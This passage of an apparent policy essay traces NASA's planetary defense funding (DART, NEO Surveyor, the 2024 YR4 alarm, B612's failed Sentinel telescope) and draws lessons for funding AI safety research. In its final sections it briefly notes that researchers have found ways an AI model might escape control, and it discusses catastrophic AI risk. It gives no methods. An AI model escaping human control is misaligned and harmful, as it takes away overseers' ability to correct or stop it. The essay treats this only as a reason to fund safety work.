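NASA's budget for planetary defense eventually increased about eightyfold. The figures below come from Dreier up to 2019 and from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) for later years.

| Fiscal year | Planetary defense budget |
|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million |
| 2012 | $20.4 million |
| 2014 | $40.5 million |
| 2016 | $50 million |
| 2019 | $157 million |
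| 2024 | $296.7 million |
| 2026 (request) | $304.2 million |
| 2028 (plan) | $81.0 million |

The case for searching for asteroids had hardly changed since 2005, so Dreier looks to politics to explain the funding increases. A scientific report in 2010 helped, but the two big increases of the following years came when the Obama administration wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid and NASA needed to find a suitable one. Later, Congress began funding a deflection test before NASA had formally asked for it. Dreier suspects Congress did so because a Maryland laboratory that would manage the mission had no other planetary missions lined up.

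The Chelyabinsk explosion seems to have affected funding less than one might expect. SpacePolicyOnline credits it with galvanizing interest in the threat, but Dreier notes that the White House had settled on the 2014 increase before the asteroid arrived. Protection got money mostly when it also served some other purpose, which resembles the commercial argument about AI safety. NASA kept searching for asteroids after the government gave up on sending astronauts to one, which suggests that such funding can last.

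### The deflection test and the delayed telescope

Congress gave early funding to the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). In September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. Dreier's figures for the mission, which include amounts that were still planned in 2019, add up to about $314 million, or roughly a dollar per American. The United States paid for a demonstration that benefits every other country. But a small push works only if it comes years before the impact, so it cannot protect against an asteroid that nobody has found.

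NEO Surveyor should find most of the remaining asteroids. It detects the heat asteroids give off, so it can find dark ones and those that approach from the direction of the Sun. Its designers first proposed it in 2006, under another name, and tried again in 2010 and 2015. They had to compete with science missions, and the NASA Office of Inspector General cites several assessments that this put planetary defense at a disadvantage. Six in ten Americans told pollsters that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, so public indifference doesn't explain the delay.

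Even after NASA adopted the project, its funding was unsteady. The telescope needed $174.2 million in fiscal year 2023 and received $90 million. Such funding constraints delayed the launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. Engineers were still assembling the telescope in October 2026, when NASA (2026) announced that the sunshade was ready. The survey should take 10 to 12 years, so NASA will probably meet the 2005 goal about two decades late.

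### The alarm over 2024 YR4

Governments got a more direct reason to pay attention in January 2025, when the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in December 2032 rose above 1 percent. Astronomers had discovered the asteroid, which was 40 to 90 meters across, a few weeks earlier. Such estimates usually fall to zero within days, but this one climbed, as The Space Review recounts, and NASA had to notify other government departments and the United Nations. The estimate peaked at about 3 percent, then fell to almost zero in February after new observations.

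Three months later, members of Congress discussed the scare at a hearing on NEO Surveyor, according to Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder*. The White House had just proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47 percent, but it requested 2.5 percent more for planetary defense than in the 2024 budget. The asteroid scare might explain the increase.

The increase seems to have a different explanation, because all of it was for NEO Surveyor, which was approaching launch and needed money for construction. The budget for the rest of the program, including the ground telescopes that find asteroids like 2024 YR4, would have fallen from $41 million to $38 million. The White House also wanted to cancel a mission to Apophis, an asteroid about 340 meters wide that will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in 2029.

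Congress gave NEO Surveyor $300 million for 2026, about $34 million more than the White House had requested, and kept the Apophis mission going with $20 million, according to *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026). With the $38 million requested for everything else, planetary defense would have received about $340 million. But Congress rejected nearly all the proposed cuts to NASA science, most of which had nothing to do with asteroids.

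*The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026) reports that the next year the White House again proposed cutting science by nearly half, and again spared NEO Surveyor, along with two other missions close to launch. In May 2026, a House committee backed $283.7 million to keep the telescope on schedule, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). The alarm may have helped to protect a project already under way, but there is little sign that it brought in new money. Under NASA's 2025 plan, the budget falls to $81 million once construction ends, and no further planetary defense mission follows.

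### The Sentinel telescope

While NASA hesitated, a group of scientists and former astronauts tried to fund the search for asteroids privately. In 2012, their California nonprofit, the B612 Foundation, announced a space telescope called Sentinel that would cost $450 million and find 90 percent of the asteroids wider than 140 meters. The foundation planned to raise the money from donors, much as a university does for a building, according to SpaceNews.

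NASA agreed to provide technical advice and the use of its antennas, help worth about $30 million, but no cash. In return, B612 would share its data and keep to a schedule. The schedule included a design review in October 2013 and a launch in December 2016, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Terminates Space Act Agreement with B612 Foundation for Sentinel Spacecraft*.

B612 needed $30 million to $40 million a year, but its total revenue was about $1.2 million in 2012 and $1.6 million in 2013. It spent most of the 2013 revenue on salaries, consultants and other running costs. At $1.6 million a year, paying for the telescope would have taken about 280 years, even if every dollar had gone to it. In August 2015, NASA ended the agreement because B612 had missed its milestones and NASA could no longer afford to hold resources in reserve for it. B612 vowed to continue, but *B612 Studying Smallsat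 Missions to Search for Near Earth Objects* later reported that B612 had given up on Sentinel and was looking at much smaller spacecraft. The taxpayer-funded NEO Surveyor took over the task.

Free-riding is the obvious explanation for Sentinel's failure to raise enough money. Someone who pays for a university building gets their name on it, but donors to Sentinel would have been no safer from asteroids than people who gave nothing. Donors could also have thought that finding asteroids was NASA's job, or doubted that a small nonprofit could build a spacecraft. One case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

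The attempt may even have delayed the public telescope. Mark Sykes, a member of the team that proposed what became NEO Surveyor, told Scientific American that "the promise of something for free was impeding NASA" from investing in its own. Sykes was not neutral, since his team was competing for that money, but officials could plausibly have put off buying something that a charity had offered to give them.

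### Why AI safety may be harder to fund

The funding records of planetary defense and pandemic preparedness mainly cover governments and donors, so they provide little evidence about how a company will divide its chips and more about whether anyone else will do the safety work that companies leave undone. Two fields are also a small sample, and AI differs from both in important ways.

Private firms don't create asteroids, and no company lost sales or lobbyist had reason to object when NASA expanded its search, yet the search still fell two decades behind. New viruses also come mostly from nature, and vaccine makers welcome public spending on preparedness because they receive much of it. A rule that moved compute from capability research to safety, however, would cost some of the world's most valuable companies money.

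A country also gains no advantage over its rivals by ignoring asteroids, and the United States could run DART whether or not China did the same. One country can protect the whole world from asteroids. In AI, one country could discover safety methods for everyone but couldn't apply them on everyone's behalf. Pandemic preparedness falls in between, since each country can protect its own people first, but an outbreak that one country fails to detect can spread to all of them.

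Known odds make it easier to set a goal and notice when a government misses it. Because astronomers can estimate how many asteroids remain, Congress could see that NASA had found only half as many as the law required, and in 2022 it ordered annual reports until NASA catches up. Researchers have found some of the ways an AI model might escape control, but nobody can say what percentage. A government could therefore fund safety research for years without knowing how much closer it was to success.

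Slow, interrupted funding was also tolerable for asteroid defense because the danger doesn't grow while governments argue. The same delay could be fatal with AI. At one hit every 20,000 years, the chance that a 140-meter asteroid strikes during a 20-year delay is 0.1 percent. At a risk of 1 percent a month, the example ceiling for AI companies discussed earlier, the chance of catastrophe over 20 years is 91 percent.

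### Why it may be easier

AI companies, by contrast, already have most of what the work requires. B612 had to find donors, hire a spacecraft builder and borrow NASA's antennas. OpenAI already has the chips, the researchers and the models those researchers need to study. One percent of its expected compute spending for 2026 would be more than Sentinel's full cost and more than a year of NASA's planetary defense budget, and its managers could approve that spending without waiting for Congress. Donors are also more generous. Coefficient Giving's AI budget for 2026 is more than twice what Sentinel would have cost.

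No customer will pay for a space telescope to catalog asteroids, whereas some AI safety work pays for itself. AI incidents that lead to customer complaints also happen much more often than asteroid scares or pandemics. This could sustain safety funding between crises, at least for failures that customers notice.

It helps in one respect that private firms create the danger from AI, because governments can charge them for reducing it. No one is responsible for asteroids, so taxpayers have to pay for the telescopes that detect them. A government could tax a handful of AI companies or require each to set aside compute for safety. It could also make them slow down development, an option it doesn't have with asteroids.

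But the companies' resources could also lead governments to leave the problem to them, as Sykes thought NASA had done with Sentinel. The Sentinel agreement had dated milestones, and within about three years anyone could see that B612 had missed them. OpenAI published no such milestones for its 20 percent pledge.
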